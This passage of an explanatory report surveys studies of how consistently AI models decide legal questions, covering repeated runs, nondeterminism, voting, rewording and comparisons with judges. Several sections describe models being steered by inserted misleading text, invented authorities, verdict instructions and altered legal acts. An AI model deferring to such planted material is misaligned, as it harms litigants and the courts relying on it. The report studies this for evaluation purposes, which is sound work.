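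One question concerned a Colorado law that barred lawyers and a treatment programme from using criminal records to find people to advertise to. Over 20 runs each, Claude's answers split 11 to 9, GPT-4o's 12 to 8 and Gemini's 10 to 10. Part of the legal test was whether the restriction went further than necessary, and the models found that it did in some runs but not in others. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers from the experiment found none of the analysis unsound. A lawyer who saw only one answer would have had no reason to suspect that the next might contradict it.

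One odd answer in 20 is enough to make a question unstable, so the instability rates are much higher than the chance that two people with the same case would get different verdicts. If a model favours one side 95% of the time, 20 runs have a 64% chance of including both answers, but two runs have less than a 10% chance of differing. Even if the models split evenly on every unstable question, two runs would disagree on only about 5% of all questions for Claude, 22% for GPT-4o and 25% for Gemini. The true figures are lower, since GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer in nearly every run on many of their unstable questions.

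Answers from two different models disagreed 21% to 30% of the time, so the choice of model probably mattered more than the choice of run, as it did with the Thai bar exam. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, though all three were unstable on the same 24, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance. Instability therefore seems to depend on the model as well as on the difficulty of the case.

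### When the reasons must match too

Or Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab at the University of Miami, repeated fewer questions many more times. The experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and ran each task 1,000 times on settings meant to maximise consistency. Some tasks were simple and others were complex, with more and longer parts. Cohen-Sasson described the experiment in the National Law Review in December 2025, and Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, lists what appears to be the full paper, *Stochastic Justice* (2025).

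| Type of task | Consistency on complex tasks | Consistency on simple tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying the law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

These figures do not show how often the verdict changed, because Cohen-Sasson counted answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched in meaning. Suppose a model rules 1,000 times that a non-compete clause is unenforceable, half the time because the clause lasts too long and half because it covers too large an area. It would score badly even though its verdict never changed. In the research tasks, two answers could count as inconsistent because they cited different but equally good precedents. Changes in reasoning matter on appeal, but the 17% can't be compared with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures.

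With 1,000 runs per task, the 12,000 tests cover only about a dozen tasks. The percentages are therefore precise for those tasks but weak evidence about legal questions in general.

### Newer models

The models in both experiments are now old, and no published study appears to have repeated either test on models released in 2026. The closest is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which took five of the 500 American questions, added ten from split decisions in Ireland and in England and Wales, and measured how far a better advocate could sway a model's verdict.

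Repeat tests on other material suggest that recent models are fairly stable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models judge pairs of answers on two general benchmarks, and compared each run with the majority of runs. Individual runs matched the majority about 99% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97% for GPT-5.4. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested questions about contracts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers to identical requests on 6 of 90 items in one set-up and 9 of 90 in another. But most of the items in these tests were probably less borderline than an appeal that splits the judges. The 43% figure for GPT-4o is out of date, and nobody has published a replacement.

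### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score for every possible next token. At temperature 0 it picks the token with the highest score, so identical scores produce identical text. But the scores can change slightly for reasons unrelated to the question.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a blog post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If you add 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtract 10<sup>20</sup>, you get 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if you subtract 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then add 0.1, you get 0.1.

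The order of the additions can depend on how many other people are using the service. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums partly according to the batch's size. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. Willison (2025) quotes the original post, which identifies this as the main reason nearly all commercial services give varying answers. The type and number of chips can also change the result.

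Such small differences matter only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model individually and then in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. The top two scores were within 0.05 of each other at all 62, compared with only 4.3% of steps overall. When they ran the texts individually twice, nothing changed.

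One changed token can alter the rest of an answer, because the model chooses each token based on what it has already written. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), rounding turns "eggs" into "butter", and the text that follows may then be completely different. In a legal analysis, "however" might become "moreover". A long step-by-step analysis has many points where this can happen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied more across hardware and batch sizes for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, than for other models.

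Providers can also change a model, or the software that runs it, without telling users. Such a change is less likely to explain disagreement among 20 requests to a dated version, but it could easily explain a different answer six months later. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that Carissa Chen put 100 questions about interpreting historical texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and concluded that the answers were inconsistent over time. Users can often request a fixed version, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a model's verdicts varied even then.

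Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not tell which of these causes produced their results, because the companies don't disclose how they run their models.

### Making the output identical

Engineers can now remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab released software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that such methods roughly halve the speed. Storing numbers with more digits also works. In their tests, 32-bit numbers produced no changed tokens but took roughly twice the memory and computation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text in the usual way, checks it against a calculation with a fixed order, and corrects any token that differs.

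*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such work that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem". Cohen-Sasson's view that inconsistency is virtually impossible to eliminate from the top models now seems too pessimistic about the technology. But it still fairly describes the position of a law firm that buys access to a commercial model, because the firm can't choose how the provider's servers add numbers.

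A buyer who tests a model on texts of only one length could also miss the problem. One model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty examined was perfectly stable on texts of 512 tokens, whatever the batch size, but on texts of 384 tokens its scores changed slightly at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16.

Perfect repeatability does not make the outcome of a near-tie less arbitrary. Suppose the scores for "Colorado" and "the lawyers" are almost equal, and a deterministic system always picks Colorado. The next litigant's file will have different names and slightly different phrasing, and either could change the result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Recording the result and reusing it for any family with an identical file would have been a weak defence.

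A model can be a stable but arbitrary judge. On one of the two benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat consistency of the 17 models tested, yet it reversed 18.9% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that a model can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming less consistent across reworded prompts.

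Determinism is still worth having because it lets a reviewer replay the decision exactly and prevents a party from resubmitting the same file until it wins. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) mentions replay and audit trails among the uses of reproducible output. But determinism also hides how close the case was, which repeated runs can reveal when the output is allowed to vary.

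### Taking a majority vote

The usual remedy is to run the question several times and take the most common verdict, much as a panel of moderators would. The table shows how often two identical cases would still get different verdicts, depending on p, the probability that a single run favours the claimant.

| Probability that one run favours the claimant | Two single verdicts differ | Two majorities of 11 differ | Two majorities of 101 differ |
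|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 37% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At p = 0.6, for example, the majority of 11 runs favours the claimant with probability 0.754, so two such votes disagree with probability 2 × 0.754 × 0.246, or about 0.37. As with the panels, voting helps least on close cases, unless the model is run about a hundred times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern in practice. A single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average, and 11 runs raised this to 95%, but hard questions could need more than 50 runs.

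The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, which may be false at temperature 0. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics from batches of 16, 32 and 64, apparently because the software used the same method of addition for all three. Eleven runs on a busy server might therefore repeat one calculation eleven times and give a unanimous result even when the model was close to a tie. At a higher temperature, the split in the votes would better reflect how close it was.

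Voting can't correct an error that a model makes every time. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the leading models took a 77-question American law school admission test five times, and their few errors were the same in every run. Polling different models may not help either. In the *Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, one of three human examiners read the marking rules differently from the other two on some contested answers. None of 26 models reproduced that minority reading, so a vote among them would have hidden the disagreement.

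The size of the majority may be more useful than the verdict. Suppose a court accepts the model's answer only if at least 9 of 11 independent runs agree, and sends the remaining cases to a person. A case with p = 0.6 would go to a person about 87% of the time, and one with p = 0.95 less than 2% of the time. *Jagged Judges* (2026) suggests asking several models instead. The size of the majority among nine models predicted which verdicts would be unstable better (average correlation 0.59) than repeated runs of one model did (0.42).

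### Splitting the case into smaller questions

Cohen-Sasson also recommends breaking a long task into short questions, because consistency was much higher on the simple tasks. Some of that difference arises because a longer task has more parts on which two runs can differ. If an analysis has five parts, and two runs match on each part 90% of the time independently, they will match on all five only 59% of the time. Asking the five questions separately and combining the answers would still give 59%.

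Splitting does more than this only if a model answers a question more consistently alone than among others. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* offers little evidence that it does. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 7 of its 90 answers when the study varied how much output it requested at once, and 5 when the study varied the order of the answers. It changed about as many when the request stayed the same.

A better reason to split a case into separate questions is to find which part is in doubt. In the Colorado dispute, this might have shown that the models' answers varied mainly on whether the restriction went further than necessary, and a person could then have concentrated on that question.

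Another problem is that voting on each question separately can give a different result from voting on the verdict. Suppose a claimant must prove both a breach and a loss. One run finds both, a second finds only the breach and a third finds only the loss. The claimant loses two of the three verdicts, but separate votes find a breach by two to one and a loss by two to one, so the claimant wins. Whoever sets up the system has to choose between these methods before the cases arrive, because a choice made afterwards could be used to decide who wins.

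## Rewording a case or changing one fact

People with the same dispute will describe it in different words, and disputes that look alike will usually differ in some fact. Asking an AI system an identical question many times does not test how it handles either situation. A sound decision-maker should change its verdict when a new fact changes the outcome under the rule, but not when only the wording changes.

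### The trampoline case

Judge Newsom's question about "landscaping" arose in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 2024. A contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's yard, and a child got hurt on it. The contractor's insurance policy covered landscaping, and he wanted his insurer to cover the resulting lawsuit. Newsom found dictionaries of little help. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to make a yard prettier would exclude regrading a slope to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done at home and considered landscaping.

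Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. Both answered that it could, but the contractor still lost. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman write in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the applicable law and the parties' earlier dealings would have settled the case whatever the chatbots said. Newsom described the experiment in a concurrence, which is a non-binding separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result.

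The argument for asking a language model was that American courts often read a contract as an ordinary speaker would, and models might predict how people use a word because they learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing. Newsom proposed only that judges consider the idea. He acknowledged that models make things up and miss speech nobody wrote down, and that lawyers or judges might try to manipulate them.

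Critics doubt both the answers and the theory behind them. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who improvises the questions. They add that even a perfectly repeatable answer might measure the wrong thing, since nobody has shown that a model's text predictions match ordinary speakers' judgments. Nielsen and colleagues blame the chat window, which shows one answer without showing how much others would vary and leaves a poor record for checking it. They also suspect that judges will use chatbots mostly in hard cases, where the answers may be least reliable.

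In a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", Newsom collected several answers from several models and looked for what they had in common. This guards against one odd answer, but he gave every model the same wording, so an oddly worded question could have skewed all the answers.

### Nine ways to ask about one policy

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording matters. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, each phrased in nine ways. Other researchers had adapted the disputes from real contracts. In one, a policy covers "car accessories" and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS unit. The table shows shortened versions of the nine phrasings, using the example of a contractor called John.

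With nine answers and two possible verdicts, one verdict always has a majority. The right-hand column shows how often each phrasing produced the minority verdict across all 2,070 pairings of a dispute and a model.

| Phrasing | Share of minority verdicts |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
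| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |

Both verdicts appeared among the nine answers in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations. Random word choice can't explain this, because the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of sampling an answer.

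Still, the figure exaggerates how unstable a useful model would be. One different answer out of nine is enough to break unanimity, and some of these models' answers hardly depended on the dispute. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. A model that always said "yes" and always picked option A would find John covered under five phrasings and not covered under four, whatever the facts. The instruction-tuned version of the smallest Llama model split 5 to 4 on 129 of the 138 disputes.

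GPT-4 did much better. On 125 disputes, at least seven of its nine answers agreed. At least eight agreed on 68, and all nine agreed on only five. Based on these counts, two randomly chosen phrasings of the same dispute would get opposite verdicts about 31% of the time.

The result also depends on the choice of phrasings. Four of them (the two with "disagree", the one asking for agreement that John is not covered, and the first multiple-choice version) produced two thirds of all minority verdicts. The other five agreed with one another in 33% of combinations. A judge is unlikely to ask whether a chatbot disagrees that John is not covered, and people find such questions confusing too. But a lawyer who wants a particular answer might try every version and submit the most favourable one, which critics call "prompt shopping". Changes in wording other than negation can also affect the answer. Purushothama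 and colleagues cite earlier work by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions and also found that wording considerably influenced the answers.

Apart from GPT-4, they chose models with little training beyond reading text and following instructions, because Newsom's argument rests on how much text models read. The experiment is good evidence against that argument but weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which would probably handle the negations better.

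About 30 people had judged each dispute in the earlier study, so the researchers could also compare the models' answers with those of ordinary speakers. For the plain question, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variance in the share of people who said "covered". With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, they predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". One large error involved a policy that covers "escape of water". An artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people said the damage was covered.

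Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six too many for a tool of this kind. Whether it is too many depends on the alternative. A judge's own guess about what ordinary people think could be wrong just as often, but the experiment didn't test judges.

### Subtracting the model's own noise

The *JudgeSense* benchmark used gentler rewordings. Its 880 items ask for everyday evaluations rather than legal rulings: whether a statement is true, how coherent a summary is from 1 to 5, which of two passages better answers a query, and which of two responses people would prefer. Each item comes with two wordings of its instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" None of the wordings swaps the meaning of yes and no, but an earlier version of the benchmark included one that did. That wording inflated disagreement for every model and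 was one of the faults that led to the version's withdrawal.

Relative to each model's repeat agreement, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on truth, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. Much of the drop on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the drop was 7.4 points. So on two-way questions without negations, rewording has a real but modest effect, far smaller than one would expect from the nine insurance phrasings.

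Three models' coherence ratings show how a small loss can mislead.

| Model | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, reworded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% | 33.2 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 6.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.2% | 72.0% | 2.2 points |

Llama never contradicted itself on identical instructions, so its whole loss comes from the wording. DeepSeek has the smallest loss, but it disagrees with itself about a quarter of the time even when the instructions are identical. *JudgeSense* therefore excludes any measurement with repeat agreement below 90% from its main averages.

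Noise in a model's answers hides the effect of rewording. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with yes with probability p under one wording and q under another, rewording reduces agreement between answers by (p − q)². Suppose the claimant has a 60% chance of winning under the first wording and 40% under the second. Two answers agree 52% of the time when the wording is the same and 48% when it differs. Agreement falls by only 4 percentage points, although the second wording cuts the claimant's chance of winning by a third.

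Majority voting makes this worse. With 101 independent runs per case, the first wording would win about 98% of the time and the second about 2%, so the two verdicts would agree in only about 4% of cases. Voting over identical prompts removes the random variation between runs but not the effect of the wording. A system that votes should therefore vary the wording between runs.

The baseline also depends on the software around the model. When Claude Haiku ran through an agent program instead of being called directly, its loss on the truth questions shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0. The loss shrank because the model's agreement with itself fell from 100% to 91%, not because it became more robust to wording. Its agreement across wordings also fell.

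### Does rewording matter most at the border?

If small changes in wording change a model's answer only when the model is nearly undecided, answers should flip more often on borderline items than on clear ones. *Not Self-Decidable* reports the best available test, but its models sorted conditions into those a fixed check could settle and those that need judgment, rather than deciding cases. The conditions came from regulations and from the rules of an automated credit agent. For example, a computer can check whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was adequate.

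An item counted as borderline if the four models had disagreed about its label, and as clear if they had all agreed. The study then restated each item in two ways, by wrapping it in neutral template text and by having another model paraphrase it. The table shows how often each model changed its label when an item was restated.

| Model | Template, borderline | Template, clear | Paraphrase, borderline | Paraphrase, clear |
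|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

The flip rate was higher for borderline items in seven of the eight comparisons, and much higher in four. The exception was Llama, which flipped slightly more on clear items under the template. Ordinary noise probably explains little of the difference between borderline and clear items. When the study repeated the labelling task months later, GPT-4o reproduced 97.2% of its labels and Opus 99.0%, although borderline labels may repeat less well than the average.

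The study's borderline items are those that models labeled differently, and competent people might disagree about different items. Its results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that a model's label is often less stable on items that other models would label differently. This is still useful to a platform, because it can find such items without paying people to label them.

### Two grams or twenty

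Courts also need to know whether a model detects small differences that matter. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, divide changes to a criminal case into legally relevant and irrelevant ones. A change is relevant if it affects a condition in the law, such as the defendant's intent, the amount involved or an exception like self-defence. It is irrelevant if it affects only details such as the defendant's wealth or gender, the order of the story or the writing style.

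One of their examples involves Article 347 of China's criminal law, on drug trafficking. As they encode it, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine without serious circumstances carries up to three years in prison, and selling 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. Suppose a man sells 2 grams to an acquaintance who pays by phone. If the buyer pays in cash instead, the sentence should stay the same. If the man sells 20 grams, the minimum sentence is more than twice the previous maximum. But selling 3 grams instead of 2 doesn't change the sentencing range, because both amounts are under 10 grams. Whether a fact is relevant therefore depends on the rule and on the other facts, so a model can't learn a fixed list of details to ignore.

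The researchers built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, each with a record of which articles applied before and after the change. A stricter score counts an answer as a success only if the complete list of articles is right after a relevant change, because counting every changed answer would reward a model for switching to the wrong article. GPT-5.2 met this standard in 69% of cases, and in 74% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

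Their own system, LexGuard, reached 77%. It first translates each article into logical conditions. Then two copies of GPT-5.2, one prosecuting and one defending, read the case, list the facts and propose articles. Finally a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests whether the listed facts satisfy each proposed article's conditions and discards the articles that fail. The defendant's wealth can't influence this last step because none of the formulas include it. Each case takes about ten model calls and just under two minutes, and costs about eight cents.

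The main test of changes that should not matter added misleading text to the case, such as an invented authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. It tests manipulation more than irrelevant facts like gender. GPT-5.2 kept exactly the same list of articles in only 6% of pairs, and LexGuard in 26%. These low figures are hard to interpret because the real cases in the study's datasets involve four or five articles on average, so the list can change when the main offence doesn't. The study's measures also don't include how often the list changes when the same case is run again, and GPT-5.2 may often produce a different one.

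The solver's conclusions are only as reliable as the facts it receives. In an example from the paper's appendix, the case description mentions a drug seller's earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. The prosecuting model described these as several earlier convictions, and the defending model also listed prior convictions. The solver then approved the article that punishes repeat offenders more heavily. That article requires an earlier prison sentence, so although the solver's logic was valid, the case file didn't support its conclusion.

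Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such errors carry through the system, and that it can't fully capture provisions that lawmakers left vague on purpose. This limits its value for borderline cases. A solver can apply a 10-gram threshold perfectly, but someone must first decide whether the trampoline counts as "landscaping".

### When the law in the file is wrong

A case can also come out differently because the law has changed. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the text of the two relevant acts, and then with altered versions of those acts. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relation between the acts to suggest a wrong answer without stating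 it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

| Model | From memory | With correct acts | With altered acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered acts steered three of these models to wrong answers. The researchers conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. The comparison between Llama and GPT-OSS supports this, but the evidence within model families is weaker. GPT-OSS scored about the same with 20 billion parameters as with 120 billion, and the larger of two Qwen models resisted slightly better than the smaller.

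With misleading material, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law, despite the argument that law is especially vulnerable because its answers depend on authority rather than physical facts. GPT-OSS 120B still answered 54.8% of the medical questions correctly, but Gemini answered only 18.8% correctly.

A model may be wrong to resist such a change. If Parliament really had moved an act's expiry date, a model that trusted its memory over the new text would be applying outdated law. A genuine amendment and a forged one can look identical in a prompt, yet the model should follow the first and reject the second. It can't reliably tell them apart by reasoning harder about the text. The court or company that runs the model can reduce the risk by fetching the current law from the official register instead of relying on the version a party has supplied.

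## GPT-5 and federal judges decide the same cases

A model given the correct law may still not apply it as a judge would. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, tested this by giving language models cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a case about a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

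### Which state's law?

Klerman and Spamann (2022) devised the case for *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide it. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and the lawsuit was filed in Wyoming or South Dakota. Only one of the two possible laws capped the damages, so the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, a question lawyers call choice of law.

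Wyoming courts decide which state's law applies by a rule, *lex loci delicti*, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a standard from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law. They look for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, weighing connections such as where the injury happened and where the parties live. If both parties come from the same state, that state's law usually governs any limit on damages between them, because the limit mainly concerns that state.

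| Place of accident | Home of both parties | Law that applies in a Wyoming court | Law that applies in a South Dakota court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |

Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the file made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, which should make no legal difference. That produced eight versions of the case. Each judge saw only one, so seven or eight judges decided each version.

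Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did, and no evidence that sympathy mattered. In a summary for a blog on conflict of laws, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard. Judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. According to Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft, many also awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

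Judges could score 52% on a question with two answers without deciding at random. A judge who always awarded full compensation would be right in half of the versions. So would a judge who always applied the law of the accident state, because that is correct in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. A court of such judges could agree perfectly and still score 50%. With only 61 judges, the figure could also easily be 12 points too high or too low by chance.

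GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every version, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models in the study departed from the law, as the judges did.

Posner and Saran kept Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error, which is any departure from the law. They acknowledge that some "errors" under a standard may be lawful uses of the discretion it gives judges, and that there is some uncertainty about South Dakota's approach. A score of 100% on the South Dakota versions therefore means that GPT-5 always agreed with the researchers' reading of the standard. The score is closer to a measure of accuracy on the Wyoming versions, where the rule leaves little room for argument.

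The result covers only eight versions of one dispute, however many times the researchers ran the models. The judges' experiment was public years before GPT-5 came out, so the model's training data may have included discussions of it. In a real court, a judge's law clerks would normally research a technical question like this one. The experiment shows that GPT-5 can apply choice-of-law doctrine reliably, but federal courts probably get it wrong less often than the experiment suggests.

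### The war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran had run a similar test a year earlier with an older model. They used a case that Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had adapted for federal judges from a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether a precedent supported the decision under appeal and whether the file made the defendant sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

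*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that GPT-4o did the reverse. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved in much the same way. Posner and Saran called the model a "formalist judge".

The evidence about the judges is weaker than this contrast suggests. Spamann and Klöhn had 32 judges (Posner and Saran count 31), so about 16 saw each precedent. With groups that small, the precedent would have had to change the rate by roughly 33 percentage points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. The precedent was also weak by design, and judges may have had good legal reasons to give it little weight.

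Sympathy had a large effect in this experiment but no visible effect in the car-accident experiment, which had about twice as many judges. The car-accident experiment could still have missed a modest effect. The popular summary that judges are swayed by sympathy while models follow the law rests mainly on the smaller experiment. In the car-accident experiment, judges departed from the law for some reason other than sympathy.

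Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran edited, attributes this to something deeply embedded in the model's architecture. That claim is too strong, because a different instruction can make the same model disregard the law altogether.

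### Law or justice, but not both

The evidence for this comes from six experiments by Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. The experiments used short scenarios in which people often feel torn between following a rule and doing justice in the particular case. Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions.

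The people weighed both law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasoning. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but changed the models' answers little. Mentioning sympathy or asking the models to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less formalist, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

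Suppose a benefits office must receive claims within 30 days. One claimant is a day late because she was in hospital, and another is six months late because he forgot. Many officials would accept the first claim and refuse the second, which is the compromise most people would want. If the models behaved as they did in the experiments, they would refuse both claims when told to follow the law, and could accept both when told to do justice if both claimants needed the money.

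This can be reconciled with the finding by Nunes and colleagues that both the text and the purpose of a rule influenced models' answers, because purpose helps determine what a rule means. A model can decide that a guide dog falls outside a ban meant for noisy pets and still be applying the ban. The hospital patient can't make a similar argument, because everyone agrees what "30 days" means and that she missed the deadline. To help her, a decision-maker must set the rule aside, and the models rarely do that unless someone tells them to ignore rules generally.

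Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing many people with only three models. The rest is harder to dismiss, because in these scenarios each model's decisions consistently followed one consideration, while people differed in how much weight they gave law and justice.

### Why the same model looks steady and unstable

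These findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which models contradicted themselves about the same appeal or changed their answer when someone rephrased the question, but the studies differ in several ways.

| Study | Models | What made the case hard | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silicon Formalism* | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others | A technical legal test, with sympathy as a distraction | Court, place of accident, sympathy | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always correct |
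| Posner and Saran | GPT-4o | Precedent against sympathy | Precedent, sympathy | Followed precedent |
| Katz and Zamir | GPT-4o and two others | Law against justice | Instructions, precedents, reasons | Far less noise than people |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | GPT-4o and others | Law against law | Nothing | GPT-4o unstable on 43% of questions |
| Purushothama and colleagues | GPT-4 and 14 others | Unclear words in insurance policies | Phrasing | Both verdicts in nearly every dispute |

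GPT-4o appears in three of the five studies and was steady in two but unstable in the third, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. The kind of question explains the difference better. In the war-crimes appeal and the scenarios about justice, the law favored one answer and something outside the law favored the other. A formalist model can decide such cases easily because it gives almost no weight to the second consideration. Formalism doesn't help with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's split appeals, where the legal arguments on both sides are about equally strong and a slight change in the calculation can change the answer.

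Formalism can explain both results. A formalist model answers consistently when only sympathy or justice favors departing from the law, but inconsistently when the legal arguments are balanced. Balanced cases are closer to what lawyers mean by hard cases. So GPT-5's perfect score is no evidence that it would give the same answer 20 times about an evenly balanced appeal.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have firmer views about split decisions. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy* (2026), Claude Opus 5 supported the court over the dissenting judge 97% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so about 95% of the time. Nearly undecided models would have sided with the dissent much more often. But a model could also get this result by recognising famous decisions or by deferring to court majorities. The preference also weakened when the study supplied a profile of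 a legal outlook that matched the dissent. GPT-5.6 Sol's support for the dissent then rose from 5% to 36%, and Gemini's from 5% to 53%.

*Silicon Formalism* varied facts that should change the outcome and facts that should not. GPT-5's perfect score on those eight versions doesn't show that it would also answer correctly if a question were phrased to mislead it. The insurance study tested mostly older models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 would get such a question wrong.

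A model can also be unstable and still vary less than people do. When three judges split two to one, two of the three pairs of judges disagree. Two runs of GPT-4o on the same question disagreed, on average, at most 22% of the time. This comparison favors the model because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose appeals on which the judges had disagreed. A fair test would give the same summaries to new judges, who might well disagree more often than the runs do.

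### The case for the formalist

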